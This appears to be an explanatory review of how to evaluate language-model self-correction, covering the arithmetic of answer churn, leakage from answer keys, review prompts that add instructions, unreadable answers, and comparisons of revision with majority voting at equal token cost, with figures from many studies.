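Write d for the damage rate, f for the repair rate and a for the accuracy before a round. After the round, the right answers are those that stayed right plus those the model has just fixed:

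new accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − d − f)a

At the plateau, another round changes nothing, so the new accuracy equals the old one. Calling this level P and solving P = f + (1 − d − f)P gives

P = f / (f + d)

This is the break-even accuracy again. A model below it gains with each round, a model above it loses, and both approach the same level. To see how fast, subtract P from both sides of the equation for the new accuracy:

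new accuracy − P = (1 − d − f)(a − P)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the plateau by 1 − d − f. After t rounds, starting from accuracy a₀,

accuracy = P + (1 − d − f)ᵗ × (a₀ − P)

Random switching among k options follows the same equation, with the plateau of 1/k given in the first section. With four options and 30% switching, f is 10%, d is 30% and P is 25%. A model that used real reasoning to revise its answers, but fixed 10% of its wrong ones and damaged 30% of its right ones, would produce exactly the same curve.

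A plateau well above 1/k rules out purely random switching but doesn't show that the model is correcting its errors. Suppose a model never looks for errors. It keeps its last answer 80% of the time and otherwise answers afresh, with a 60% chance of being right. If the evaluator plants wrong first answers on every question, accuracy climbs to 12%, 21.6% and 29.3% over three rounds and levels off at 60%. If every planted answer is right, accuracy falls to 92%, 85.6% and 80.5% and levels off at the same 60%.

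This matters for the finding that Llama3-8B always reached the same accuracy, whatever share of its planted first answers was right. Yang and colleagues mostly used a prompt that just asks the question again, so an obvious possible explanation is that the model occasionally answered afresh. If the model started from its own answers, occasionally answering afresh would leave its accuracy flat. A rise from its usual accuracy to a higher plateau would therefore be more informative than convergence from planted answers.

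The prompt can also change the plateau. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" about its answers to maths problems, its accuracy fell round by round towards a lower level. They suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest plateau. An evaluator who does this should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the result on another, because the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to be too high.

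The equation also assumes that both rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues found that they were nearly constant for Llama3-8B, but they are not for people. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, 72 of 79 students changed at least one answer on a 78-question exam and gained 1.4 points on average from their first changes. Nineteen of them changed an answer again and gained only 0.11 points on average, probably because they had already made the easy repairs. Most of these later changes went from one wrong option to another.

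A second round of review can therefore help explain a large gain in the first. If Llama-3.1-8B kept the repair and damage rates that Zhang measured on maths, its accuracy would rise from 43.0% to 54.7% in a second round and 60.1% in a third. If accuracy stayed near 43% instead, the first round had probably fixed a limited batch of answers, such as ones the grader could not read. The evaluator could check the 381 repaired answers for that.

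## Removing help from correct labels, better prompts and answer formats

Accuracy can rise after a review for three reasons other than churn or self-correction. The procedure may use the answer key to decide which answers to revise. The review prompt may contain instructions that the first prompt left out. Or the grading software may mark the first answer wrong because it cannot read it, but be able to read the revised one.

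### Stopping when the answer is right

*Oracle labels* are correct answers that a procedure uses during revision, not only for scoring at the end. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found them in two well-known methods from 2023. RCI, which has a model criticise and improve its answers, used them to skip answers that were already right. Reflexion, in one of its experiments, told the model whether its answer was correct. A procedure that revises only wrong answers can't make a right answer wrong, so its score can't fall.

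Huang and colleagues changed how researchers interpret such results. They repeated the tests with labels, allowing up to two rounds of revision, then ran them again without labels. The tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, five-option questions about everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, questions that require facts from several articles.

| | First answer | Revised with labels | Revised without labels |
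|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Without the correct labels, every gain from revision became a loss. The largest difference was for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where revision raised accuracy by 13.9 points with the labels and lowered it by 34 without them.

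The first version of the paper, but not the later ones, also compared the models with random guessing. The guesser starts with the model's first answers and uses the same stopping rule. Whenever the key says an answer is wrong, it picks at random from the options it has not yet tried. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the arithmetic is:

1. At first, 75.8% of answers are right and 24.2% are wrong. Four options remain for each wrong answer, so a guess fixes a quarter of them, or 6.05 points. Accuracy rises to 81.85%.
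2. Now 18.15% are wrong and three options remain. A guess fixes a third of them, which is another 6.05 points, and accuracy reaches 87.9%.
3. Two more rounds add 6.05 points each and bring accuracy to 100%.

With k options and a first accuracy of A, the guesser's accuracy after t rounds is

A + (1 − A) × t/(k − 1)

(The formula printed in the paper is off by one, but the reported scores agree with this one.)

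After two rounds, GPT-3.5's 89.7% was only 1.8 points above the guesser's 87.9%. GPT-4 lost to the guesser by 85.5% to 91.0%.

GPT-3.5 showed some skill. It fixed about 170 of its 296 errors, compared with the 148 expected from guessing, and chance would seldom produce a difference that large. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the questions and fixed seven of its 36 errors, when guessing would have fixed about 18. One likely reason is that GPT-4 tended to keep its original answer, while random guessing always picked a different one.

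On open-ended questions, where guesses almost never succeed, the equivalent control is to have the model retry the questions it got wrong from scratch, under the same stopping rule. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5, given correct labels, fixed 35% of its errors in up to two rounds. By the retest formula, a single fresh attempt would fix as many if the retest correlation were 0.54. Huang and colleagues did not measure this correlation, so the gain may not involve any self-correction.

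They also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, again without labels. Accuracy fell with every prompt, but by very different amounts. Llama-2 dropped from 64% on CommonSenseQA to between 24% and 43%, depending on the prompt and the round. GPT-4-Turbo's smallest loss was half a point, or one question out of 200. Losses also vary between studies. GPT-3.5 lost far less in a similar test by Liu and colleagues.

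Results from newer models are mixed. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found that review without labels lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1% on four-option maths questions. But when Stav and colleagues pooled results across their models, review without labels raised accuracy on every benchmark they tried. The claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, that language models cannot yet self-correct reasoning, is therefore too strong as a general rule for current models. Tests that use correct labels to decide when a new model stops revising would still need the same controls, because the effect of the labels is a separate matter.

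### Telling the model that it was wrong

A procedure can also leak part of the answer key by telling the model whether its answer was right. On a yes/no question, "your answer was wrong" gives away the right answer. On a four-option question, the same feedback rules out one option, so a model that picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time.

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on 709 questions in which the model had to pick which of four explanations matched a given answer to a maths problem. They compared an ordinary review with one in which the model was told whether its first answer was right. The last column shows the score a guesser with the same information would get by keeping every right answer and replacing every wrong one at random.

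| | First answer | Ordinary review | Told right or wrong | Wrong answers repaired when told | Guesser told the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 17.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 33.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 37.2% | 88.6% |

All four models scored lower after an ordinary review and higher when told whether they were right, but none beat the guesser. Mistral and Llama corrected about half as many errors as guessing would. Claude corrected slightly more, but it also abandoned 2.7% of its right answers after being told they were right. A fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, had the highest correction rate, at 41.3%.

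In this test, much of the benefit came from keeping right answers from being changed. GPT-4o corrected errors at exactly the rate of guessing, but still scored 7.4 points higher than in its ordinary review. An evaluator who saw only the rise from 80.1% to 86.5% might conclude that GPT-4o fixes mistakes better than guessing would, which these figures do not show.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight small open models far more help. After each wrong answer, they gave the model its own reasoning alongside the correct answer and had it write a hint of one to three sentences that was not allowed to reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points.

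A control experiment replaced the hint with a short message saying that the previous answer was wrong. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points across 31 model-benchmark pairs, so more than half of the gain seen with hints may not have needed them. The averages with and without hints do not cover exactly the same tests, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to what the hints added.

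The gains from the bare message were largest where it reveals the most about the correct answer. They averaged 4.8 points on yes/no questions about sport, but only about one point on each of two open-ended maths sets. On two sets of five-option questions, they averaged 2.0 and 3.6 points, with the higher average coming almost entirely from a single model. Some of these corrections would also have happened on a fresh attempt, because the models retried only questions they had failed.

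Igitkhanian and Arakelyan treat the hint test as an upper limit, arguing that a model that can't fix its reasoning after being given the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. This is plausible, but writing a useful hint that conceals the answer is a separate skill, and a model without it could still detect an arithmetic mistake. The 4.4 points are also a share of all questions, including those the model got right at first, so the share of errors corrected was higher.

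Labels let researchers study repair separately from error detection. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used an answer key to pick out wrong solutions, then asked models to find the first faulty step and continue again from just before it. They found a "self-correction lift" of 15–31%. Models did better when they had written their reasoning as separate steps than when they had to find the error in continuous text, and this comparison is fair because both versions had the same help from the key. The 15–31% does not measure unaided self-correction, especially as some of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The paper reports results without labels separately, and any claim about unaided self-correction should rest on those.

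### Instructions that arrive only with the review

A review prompt often explains the task better than the first prompt did. The model may then improve its answer because it has a clearer description of what the evaluator wanted.

Huang and colleagues found a clear case in a test of Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output. The task, CommonGen-Hard, is to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and the score is the share of concepts covered. The original first prompt didn't clearly require the text to include all of them, but the feedback stage included instructions to identify missing concepts and add them.

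Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts. They then applied the original revision procedure to the new first answers.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original first prompt | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| First prompt that asks for every concept | 81.8% | 75.1% |

With the original prompt, revision appears to add 8.1 points. Adding the extra sentence to the prompt raises the score by 28.8 points without any revision, and revising those better texts lowers it by 6.7 points. The revised versions also took seven calls to the model, compared with one for a first answer.

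An evaluator can apply the same design to any review by copying every requirement from the review prompt into the first prompt, then running the review on the new first answers. If the gain disappears, the instructions probably caused it. If some remains, the model may be benefiting from having a draft to check. This would be a good test of Claude Haiku 4.5's result on the logic puzzles, where only the review prompt asked for a clause-by-clause check.

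Kamoi and colleagues call an answer produced with every available aid a "best-possible initial response", and they found several studies that started from something worse:

- Self-Refine's first prompts for some other tasks included worked examples with wrong labels, while its revision prompts were sound.
- Experiments on making harmful text safer often didn't ask the model to avoid harmful content in the first place.
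- RARR, a method for checking facts, searched the web when revising an answer but not when writing it.

Some aids cannot be moved to the first prompt. A program that runs code and reports errors needs code to run, so Kamoi and colleagues accept that it is used only during revision. The result does not count as intrinsic self-correction.

If a researcher tries ten review prompts and keeps the best, but never changes the prompt for the first answer, the comparison favours revision. Putting too little work into the review prompt can instead produce a false negative. Kamoi and colleagues ask researchers to use strong review prompts before reporting that self-correction failed, and they note that most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including Huang and colleagues', used simple ones.

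### Answers the grader cannot read

Most benchmarks use software to find the final answer in a model's reply, for example by looking for a letter or number after an agreed marker. If the software finds nothing, it marks the answer wrong. Asking the model to review its reply gives it another chance to put the answer where the software can find it. If that answer is correct, it counts as a self-correction, even if the model gave the same answer the first time.

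In early prompts for *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) instructed models to finish with a marker and a placeholder for the answer. Some models copied the placeholder instead of filling it in, and other replies reached the length limit before the marker. These failures were not equally common before and after review, so they shifted the score.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues split the net gain into three parts:

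net gain = content change + recovered answers − lost answers

- The *content change* is repairs minus damages, counting only questions where the software could read both answers.
- *Recovered answers* are right revised answers that replaced unreadable ones.
- *Lost answers* are right first answers that unreadable ones replaced.

Each part is a share of all questions. Questions with two unreadable answers score zero both times, so they do not affect the gain. The three parts therefore always add up exactly to the gain.

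The primary study covered four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4. It included 29 combinations of model, task and, in a few cases, prompt wording. Models reviewed every answer for up to two rounds and stopped early if the answer didn't change.

Qwen3.5-9B made the largest gain of the 29, 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Recovered answers added 13.8 points and content changes added 0.8. The 2-billion-parameter model gained 8.0 points on the same test even though its readable answers got worse. Recovered answers added 10.7 points, while content changes subtracted 2.3 and lost answers subtracted 0.3. The parts don't add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

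In 12 of the combinations, at least 5% of first answers were unreadable. In those 12, format changes were larger than content changes by a median of 5.5 points.

Some gains remained. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.3 points, 3.0 of which came from changes between two readable answers. Formatting does not explain those 3.0 points, but churn or a better second prompt still could.

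### When new prompts turn a loss into a gain

Chen and colleagues later fixed their prompts by replacing the placeholder with a worked example, asking for a brief review and raising the length limits. They kept the old results for eight combinations for comparison. The effect of review changed sign in four of these, three times from a loss to a gain. In the table, the format effect is recovered answers minus lost answers, and all figures are in percentage points.

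| | Old prompts: net gain | Format | Content | New prompts: net gain | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +0.4 | +8.0 | +10.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | +0.7 | −4.7 |

In the first three rows, review appears harmful in the old results and helpful in the new ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from which answers the software could read.

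Chen and colleagues' description of the content change as small while the format effect moves doesn't fit every case. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the smallest model's content change went from +4.4 to −4.7. A fault in the old software may be responsible, because it could read a stray letter in unfinished reasoning as a multiple-choice answer. That fault can't explain Qwen3.5-2B's results on maths, where the loss from content changes shrank from 9.0 points to 2.3. The new prompts probably affected the models' reasoning as well as their formatting.

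A smaller experiment changed only the wording of the review prompt. When asked to re-derive its MMLU answers step by step, Qwen3.5-4B wrote longer replies, and more of its right answers became unreadable. The format effect fell from +10.5 points to −1.0, while the content change stayed at zero.

### Reading the same reasoning again

When a readable answer follows an unreadable one, the model may have fixed only the format, or it may have changed its answer at the same time. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both replies and added a short request for the final answer. They then made every answer readable by restricting the model's next output to one of the option letters on multiple-choice questions, or to digits and number signs on GSM8K.

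If formatting caused the gain, forcing answers should shrink the gain towards the content change. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain was 14.5 points and the content change was 0.8, a gap of 13.7. With forced answers, the gain fell to 5.3 points and the gap to 4.5, which closed 67% of the original gap.

| | Unreadable first answers | Net gain | Content change | Net gain with forced answers | Gap closed |
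|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | 19.8% | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | 18.8% | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | 22.7% | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, CommonSenseQA | 15.0% | +7.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TruthfulQA | 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU | 14.3% | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 | 85% |

The median is 71%. Chen and colleagues say it covers eight combinations, two of which closed completely. But only these six meet their requirement that at least 8% of first answers be unreadable, because the two that closed completely had 6.3% and 4.8%.

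Two of the larger gains were still about five points after the forced reading. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The model may have really changed its answer in some cases where the first answer was unreadable, or the added phrase may itself have prompted the model for a new answer.

When a first reply hits its length limit, the model may not have reached an answer, and the review then gives it more space to finish. This is extra computation, which is different from correcting the format or finding an error. Giving the first answer a higher length limit would show how much of the gain comes from the extra computation.

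In another test, Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" to an unreadable first reply and had the model continue from there. For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, this produced the right answer 63.5% of the time, while the full review did so about 19% of the time. On MMLU the review did better, by about 56% to 41%, so it probably did more there than fix the format. They treat this test as exploratory, partly because they changed the software that read the continuations after seeing where it failed.

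### Larger models

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Review raised accuracy by 8.0 to 27.5 points in all five combinations of model and task, but the content change was exactly zero in each. The largest gain came from Hy3 on MMLU, where 49% of its first answers were unreadable.

They conclude that formatting matters even more for larger models. Their evidence for this is weak, because they suspect that the larger models wrote longer replies and reached the length limit, and a higher limit might have removed most of the effect. In four of the five combinations, more than 25% of first answers were unreadable, enough to exclude a result from the primary study. The host also withdrew free access to Hy3 partway through, so its MMLU results cover only 153 of the planned 200 questions.

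The study has other limits that its authors acknowledge. They did not register their plan publicly and added the 25% rule after seeing early results. The content change covers only questions with two readable answers. Because the review itself affects which questions those are, the content change isn't a clean estimate of the effect on reasoning.

The grading software for MATH, a set of competition problems, rejected many right answers written in an unusual form. Regrading the readable answers with an algebra program changed about 28% of them from wrong to right. The content change barely moved, because the grading errors had affected first and revised answers equally. Such errors distort the net gain only if they affect one set of answers more than the other.

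Even a sensible marker can cause such an imbalance. Chen and colleagues reused a published review prompt that put the final answer between pairs of hash signs. The Qwen models also used those signs for headings, so the software misread some replies.

### Checklist

- Have the model review every answer, right or wrong. Keep the answer key out of the prompts, the choice of answers to revise and the rule for stopping.
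- If an experiment uses labels to study repair, report it separately. Give the same labels to a random guesser on multiple-choice questions, or to fresh attempts on open-ended ones.
- Put every requirement, example and usable tool from the review into the first prompt, and spend as much effort on one prompt as on the other.
- Set length limits high enough for both replies to finish, and report how many did not.
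- Report the share of unreadable answers before and after review, and split the net gain into content change, recovered answers and lost answers.
- If more than about 5% of either set is unreadable, extract the answers again from the saved replies in a fixed format. Read a sample by hand, including some that the software accepted.

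## Comparing revision with fresh attempts at equal cost

A review also lets the model write more. A method with three rounds of critique and revision can use six times as many *tokens* (words or pieces of words) as a plain answer. The model could use the same tokens to make six fresh attempts. Taking the most common of the six answers, a *majority vote* (also called self-consistency), is often more accurate than a single attempt, so a review has to be more accurate than the vote to justify the extra tokens.

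This comparison doesn't by itself test for self-correction. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then reviews its answers, fixing 40 and damaging none. That would be good evidence of self-correction, but if a vote among fresh attempts uses the same number of tokens and gets 672 right, compared with 640 after review, voting is the better use of those tokens.

### Why a vote can help when a redraw cannot

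A fresh attempt is no more likely to be right than the first, but taking the most common answer from several attempts can improve accuracy. If the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one, it tends to win the vote as the number of attempts grows, even if it makes up less than half of them.

The benefit depends on whether the wrong answers match. In the churn example, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the 1,000 items and a 30% chance on the rest. This table gives its expected accuracy in two extreme cases, with ties broken at random.

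| | One attempt | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers to an item are the same | 60.0% | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| All wrong answers to an item are different | 60.0% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

When the most common answer to a hard item is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. When the wrong answers all differ, two matching right answers are enough to win. Multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option are closer to the first case, and open-ended maths problems are usually closer to the second.

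A vote among only a few answers can also be noisy. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting among three answers lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at roughly triple the cost of one answer. Voting has no effect if the model gives the same answer every time.

### Measuring the equal-cost baseline

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, gives a cheap procedure:

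1. Run the review method on every question and count all the tokens it generates, including critiques and discarded drafts.
2. Collect a pool of 16 fresh attempts at each question, and record the answer and length of each.
3. For each vote size from 1 to 16, draw that many attempts from each pool at random, take the commonest answer and add up the tokens. Repeat this 200 times and average the accuracy and cost.
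4. Plot accuracy against cost, and read the curve at the review method's average cost. If that cost falls between two vote sizes, draw a straight line between them.
5. Compare the two methods on the same questions, and resample the questions to get a confidence interval.

For example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used 297 tokens per fresh attempt on GSM8K. Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens, enough for about six fresh attempts. Voting with that many tokens got 78.3% right, 6.3 points more than Self-Refine's 72.0%.

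Counting only generated tokens favours review methods, because it leaves out the earlier drafts they have to read. When Mirzaei counted input tokens too, one method's deficit grew from 7.7 points to 9.1. Fresh attempts can also run at the same time, while each revision has to wait for the previous one.

### Seven methods on small models

Mirzaei applied this procedure to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Besides Self-Refine, the methods were:

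- a single step-by-step answer
- Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan first
- Reflexion, which asks the model whether its answer is correct and retries if it says no
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times
- Best-of-N, in which the model picks the best of its own eight answers
- a debate between three copies of the model.

None of the methods had access to correct answers. The 7B model ran only four of them, so there are 36 comparisons in all. The table shows each method's accuracy minus voting's accuracy at the same cost, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of methods in the column.

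| | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
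| Best-of-N | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method reliably beat voting, and ten results were reliably worse. Only two of the ten remained significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. Judging by the p-values, these were the results of −14.1 and −10.1.

All 18 results in the bottom three rows, where the model inspects its own output, are negative. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results share questions and voting pools, and Mirzaei chose the grouping after seeing the results. But all 16 comparisons in a grouping fixed in advance, which had debate in place of Best-of-N, were also negative. The study could usually detect only differences of at least about five or six points, so it doesn't rule out small benefits.

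Even before accounting for cost, Self-Refine did no better than a single step-by-step answer, scoring the same in five of the six columns and lower in the sixth. Forced Reflexion never scored higher than a single answer either. Debate beat a single answer by two or three points every time, and only the equal-cost comparison shows that voting would have gained more.

Reflexion's two positive results came from the 1.5B model, which never retried a question. It labelled its first answer correct on all 300 questions, although 26% of its GSM8K answers and 54% of its MATH answers were marked wrong. The results therefore measure a single answer followed by a useless check. The 3B model retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH questions. If revision depends on the model's own check, the evaluator should report how often the model revised.

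Each call on MATH could produce at most 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. This hurts voting less because only some of its attempts have to finish. On the 109 problems where every 7B method and every fresh attempt gave a readable answer, Best-of-N moved from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above it, a significant difference. With the same filter at 3B, Plan-and-Solve was ahead of voting by a significant 8.5 points. These subsets leave out many of the harder problems, so they are not clearly a fairer comparison, but the finding that nothing beats voting depends partly on the length limit.

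### Picking an answer or counting votes

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test, because Mirzaei could count votes among the same eight answers instead of asking the model to choose one. Counting votes scored 5 to 17 points higher with the 1.5B and 3B models. With the 7B model, it scored only 2.0 points higher on GSM8K and 1.3 points higher on MATH, and neither difference was significant.

The 7B model matched the majority vote mainly because it usually chose the majority answer. It disagreed with the majority on 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions, compared with 30 for the 1.5B model. When the 7B model and the majority disagreed and one of them was right, the model was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH. These percentages come from few cases, but the same figure would be useful to measure in larger models, because a model's choice can beat the vote only if it is right in more than half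 of such disagreements.

### Retrying failed programs

Code repair produced a similar result. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models 378 short programming tasks and up to eight retries for each failed program. Retries stopped once a program passed the tests, so this is not intrinsic self-correction, but every condition used the same stopping rule.

In *blind resampling*, the model received only the original task again. In the other conditions, it also received the failed program, along with just a notice that the program was wrong, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault first. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the number of generated tokens in brackets.

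| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| Test output and diagnosis | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks at its first attempt. Blind resampling added 18.3 points, while showing the model the test output appears to have added 12.2 points and used twice as many tokens. Verma matched the number of attempts rather than tokens. Blind resampling used the fewest tokens, so a strict token match would have favoured it even more. At 7B, the small lead for diagnosis was not significant.

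The likely cause is *anchoring*, in which the model stays too close to what it already wrote. When the models could see their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

Verma also found that the loss from seeing the failed program shrinks as first-attempt accuracy rises, with a correlation of 0.96 across six configurations. Much of this happens because a model that fails fewer tasks makes fewer retries. As a share of initially failed tasks, the loss was between 14% and 18% in all four configurations of up to 3B parameters, even though first-attempt accuracy ranged from 20% to 60%. The loss was lower for the two larger models, at 11.5% for the 6.7B model and 6.5% for the 7B model, so anchoring may do less harm in larger models.

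### Debate and voting

In a debate, several copies of a model read each other's answers and then revise their own. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K. A single answer scored 76.7%. Two rounds of debate, which use nine responses, scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine fresh answers scored 88.2%. Earlier work had compared the debate with a vote over only three answers, which scored 82.5% and made debate look slightly better.

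Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a theoretical reason. They treat each copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A copy with six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. Suppose it then reads five answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, and adds one count for each. On average it gains three right counts and two wrong ones, so nine of its 15 counts are right, which is still 60%. Any one debate can raise or lower the copy's belief in the right answer, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a *martingale*.

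The conclusion depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. A model that could recognise a sound argument would give it more weight, and its expected accuracy would rise. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

In their comparison across seven benchmarks, a vote of five Qwen2.5-7B answers averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. Most of the gap comes from one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 0.2 points higher. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting still led by about two points when the arithmetic was excluded. Debate also beat voting on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%, when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. But the vote used only the five opening answers, so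 it needed less computation than debate and would be the better choice even if their scores were tied.

### Studies that favour refinement

Bilal and colleagues report some of the largest gains from refinement. Their method takes eight fresh solutions, puts each through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction, and then takes a vote among the results. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method and 29.4% with a plain vote among eight solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 81.6% and 79.0%.

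Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison matches the number of starting solutions but not the amount of computation. Refinement takes 104 calls to the model, compared with eight for the plain vote. If a sampled solution takes about as much computation as an ordinary answer, the differences they report imply that refinement used about 34 times as much computation as voting with the 1.5B model and six times as much with the 7B model.

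More votes might close the 2.6-point gap at 7B. They probably wouldn't close the 28.6-point gap at 1.5B, where going from one answer to eight added only 3.2 points. But critique also explains little of that gap, because the method still scored 55.6% without the critique stage. The first answers may have been unusually poor or hard for the grader to parse. A single answer from the 1.5B model scored 26.2%, while the instruction-tuned version that Mirzaei tested averaged 44.1% on a sample of the same problems.

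*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, a benchmark that covers more methods and larger models. Averaged across models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition maths and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA. The paper describes plain step-by-step prompting as competitive, which holds on GSM8K, where it scored 92.0% and the best review method scored 92.2%. But on competition maths and GPQA, step-by-step prompting scored below the basic prompt.

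GPQA questions normally have four options, so the starting score of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing. Random switching could raise the score only to about 25%, so it cannot explain the full gain. Unreadable first answers might explain more of the gain. One reasoning model, QWQ-32B, started at only 10.9%, which is hard to explain by lack of knowledge alone.

Tie and colleagues report token counts but do not match them across methods, and their table of token counts does not include majority voting. On 150 competition problems, a method that has the model write and answer its own checking questions scored 75.0% with 2,019 tokens, while step-by-step prompting scored 69.5% with 1,804. The token counts are fairly close, and the checking method solved about eight more problems, though a gap that size could be chance. The basic prompt scored 68.5% with 791 tokens, so a majority vote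 over two or three basic answers would have used a similar number of tokens and been the natural control.

### Two opposite results on larger models

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave refinement and voting the same token budget and found that refinement won 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models with at least 20 billion parameters. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six steps of refinement and 30.0% with a vote among six answers.

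However, the limit of 4,096 tokens applied to each attempt or step. A fresh attempt had to finish within that limit, while refinement could carry its working forward and use up to 24,576 tokens on one solution. Some of refinement's gain may therefore come from having more room to finish. On GPQA, where solutions are often shorter, most gains were under five points. A fairer test would also give fresh attempts a higher limit and count the tokens each method actually used.

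Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, let models think without such a tight limit and found the opposite. On AIME 2025 and a set of coding problems, fresh attempts beat successive revisions for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Fresh attempts still did better when the successive revisions were combined by a vote.

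Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens. The models thought much less in later rounds, sometimes for under 2,000 tokens on average, so revision used fewer tokens per solution and might do better in an equal-token test. Long prompts probably did not hurt revision, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code did not lower accuracy. Successive solutions were more alike than fresh ones, and the researchers conclude that revision explores too few alternatives, much as the small coding models did in Verma's experiment.

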